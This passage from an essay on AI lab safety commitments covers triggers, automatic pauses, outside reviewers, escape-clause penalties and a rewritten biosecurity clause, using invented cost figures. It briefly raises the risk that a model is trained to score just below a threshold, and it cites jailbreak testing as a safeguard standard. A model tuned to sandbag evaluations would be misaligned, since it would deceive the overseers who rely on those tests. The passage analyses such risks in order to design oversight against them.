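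A precise commitment isn't enough either. In 1984 President Reagan warned Pakistan not to enrich uranium beyond 5 percent. Pakistan exceeded that limit within a few years. American intelligence agencies noticed, but the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan and kept sending aid until 1990. With a precise limit, the other side also knows exactly how far it can go. A lab with a numerical threshold might train a model to score just below it, which is a reason to let an outsider choose some of the test questions and keep them secret.

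### Choices in the drafting

With a single trigger, everyone notices when a model crosses it, which answers Painter's worry about "frog-boiling", a danger that rises too gradually to alarm anyone. But Karnofsky's experience of the grey zone suggests that there may be no obvious moment of crossing, and a lab that faces one enormous consequence will look hard for reasons to say that its model hasn't crossed the trigger. Graded steps reduce that temptation because each one is less drastic. They also start earlier, so outsiders can see whether the lab takes the first one, although taking a small step is only weak evidence that the lab would take a large one. The best arrangement is probably a series of visible steps, such as notifying a regulator and then restricting internal use, that ends in a real halt.

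The length of the pause involves a similar trade-off. A full pause protects the public until the safeguards are ready, but it may cost so much that the lab won't carry it out. A short automatic pause is far more believable. In the invented example, breaking a promise cost the lab $1.5 billion on average in lost trust, while 30 days of delay cost $500 million, so the lab would wait even if it planned to release the same model with the same safeguards afterwards. During the pause, outsiders could read the test results and officials could decide whether to step in. If nobody did, an unsafe model would go on sale when the pause ended.

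Someone also has to declare that a model has crossed the threshold. The lab knows its model best and can act within hours, but the resulting pause would hurt its own interests. A third party doesn't have that conflict, though it may depend on the lab for access or income, and few organisations have the skill to do the job. METR has found that even with good access, the evidence can support several interpretations. One way to divide the task is to have a fixed test start the pause automatically and let only the third party end it. The pause then continues if the result is unclear, so the lab has a strong reason to give the third party what it needs.

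A rule with no escape clause may force a lab to do something foolish in an emergency, but an escape clause that carries no penalty removes most of the cost of abandoning the commitment. Suppose the lab in the example can use its escape clause openly and explain its reasons well enough to remove the whole audience cost. Only the $0.5 billion of expected harm to itself remains, so it will wait no longer than a month. The table shows how requiring a payment to use the clause would change the lab's wait.

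| Price of using the escape clause | Longest pause the lab would accept |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 month |
| $1 billion | 3 months |
| $2.5 billion | 6 months |

The penalty for breaking a commitment can be financial or take another form. In METR's 2023 design, it was an admission that continuing was unsafe. A financial penalty has the advantage that a lab can't reduce it with a clever explanation. The lab would need to hand over the money in advance to someone who must pay it out, because a promise to pay later would also need enforcing.

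Karnofsky's rule that goals should be ambitious but achievable applies to all of these choices. A lab will probably rewrite a promise it can't keep, as Anthropic did. But if the lab judges what is achievable, its goals can drift towards what it was going to do anyway. It helps for a framework to keep ambitious results as goals and make actions binding. No company can promise that the best state-backed hackers will fail to steal a model, since RAND doubts that anybody knows how to stop them. Publishing a test result within a week, admitting a reviewer or holding a model for 30 days may be expensive, but any company can promise to do these things because they need no invention, and a lab that doesn't do them can't claim they were impossible.

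### One clause, rewritten

Here is an invented clause of a common kind:

> If a model shows potentially dangerous biological capabilities, we will take appropriate steps before releasing it widely, which may include a pause.

A lab could release almost any model without breaking it. Six changes would make it much stronger.

| Change | Danger it removes | Cost it adds |
|---|---|---|
| A test result replaces "potentially dangerous" | The lab argues that the model isn't over the line | False alarms, and a test that the lab must keep replacing as models improve |
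| A 30-day halt starts automatically and covers internal use | A token step counts as the pause, or the lab carries on using the model in private | About $500 million in the example, even if the alarm is false |
| An outside reviewer decides when the safeguards are good enough | The lab passes its own work | The lab must share secrets with a reviewer that may be slow or wrong |
| Leaving early requires published reasons and a payment | The lab leaves quietly, or with only a good excuse | Money sits unused, and the lab pays even if leaving was right |
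| Amendments take six months and don't apply to models already in training | The lab rewrites the rule just before it would apply | A mistake in the rule stays in force for longer |
| The clause goes into the framework the lab publishes under SB 53 | Nobody outside has the power to enforce it | Legal risk, which tempts the lab to write a vaguer clause next time |

The result is longer and less comfortable to sign:

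> The reviewer will ask people with no training in biology to complete laboratory tasks that are safe stand-ins for making a weapon. If those using our model complete at least twice as many tasks as those without it, we will not release the model, or use it for anything except safety work, for 30 days. The halt will then continue until the reviewer publishes a finding that our safeguards meet the standard in the annex. Our board may end the halt early only by publishing its reasons 14 days beforehand and releasing $1 billion, already held by an independent trustee, to fund safety research at other organisations. Changes to this clause take effect after 180 days and do not apply to any model already in training. This clause is part of the framework we publish under California law.

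The annex must also be specific, or the commitment will still be vague. For instance, it could require that testers chosen by the reviewer fail to find a general jailbreak in 500 hours of work. SB 53 would still let the lab change the whole clause and take up to 30 days to announce the change, so the six-month wait binds only if a court treats ignoring it as a failure to follow the framework. A lab could remove that doubt by putting the same terms in a contract with the trustee, who could then refuse to return the money.
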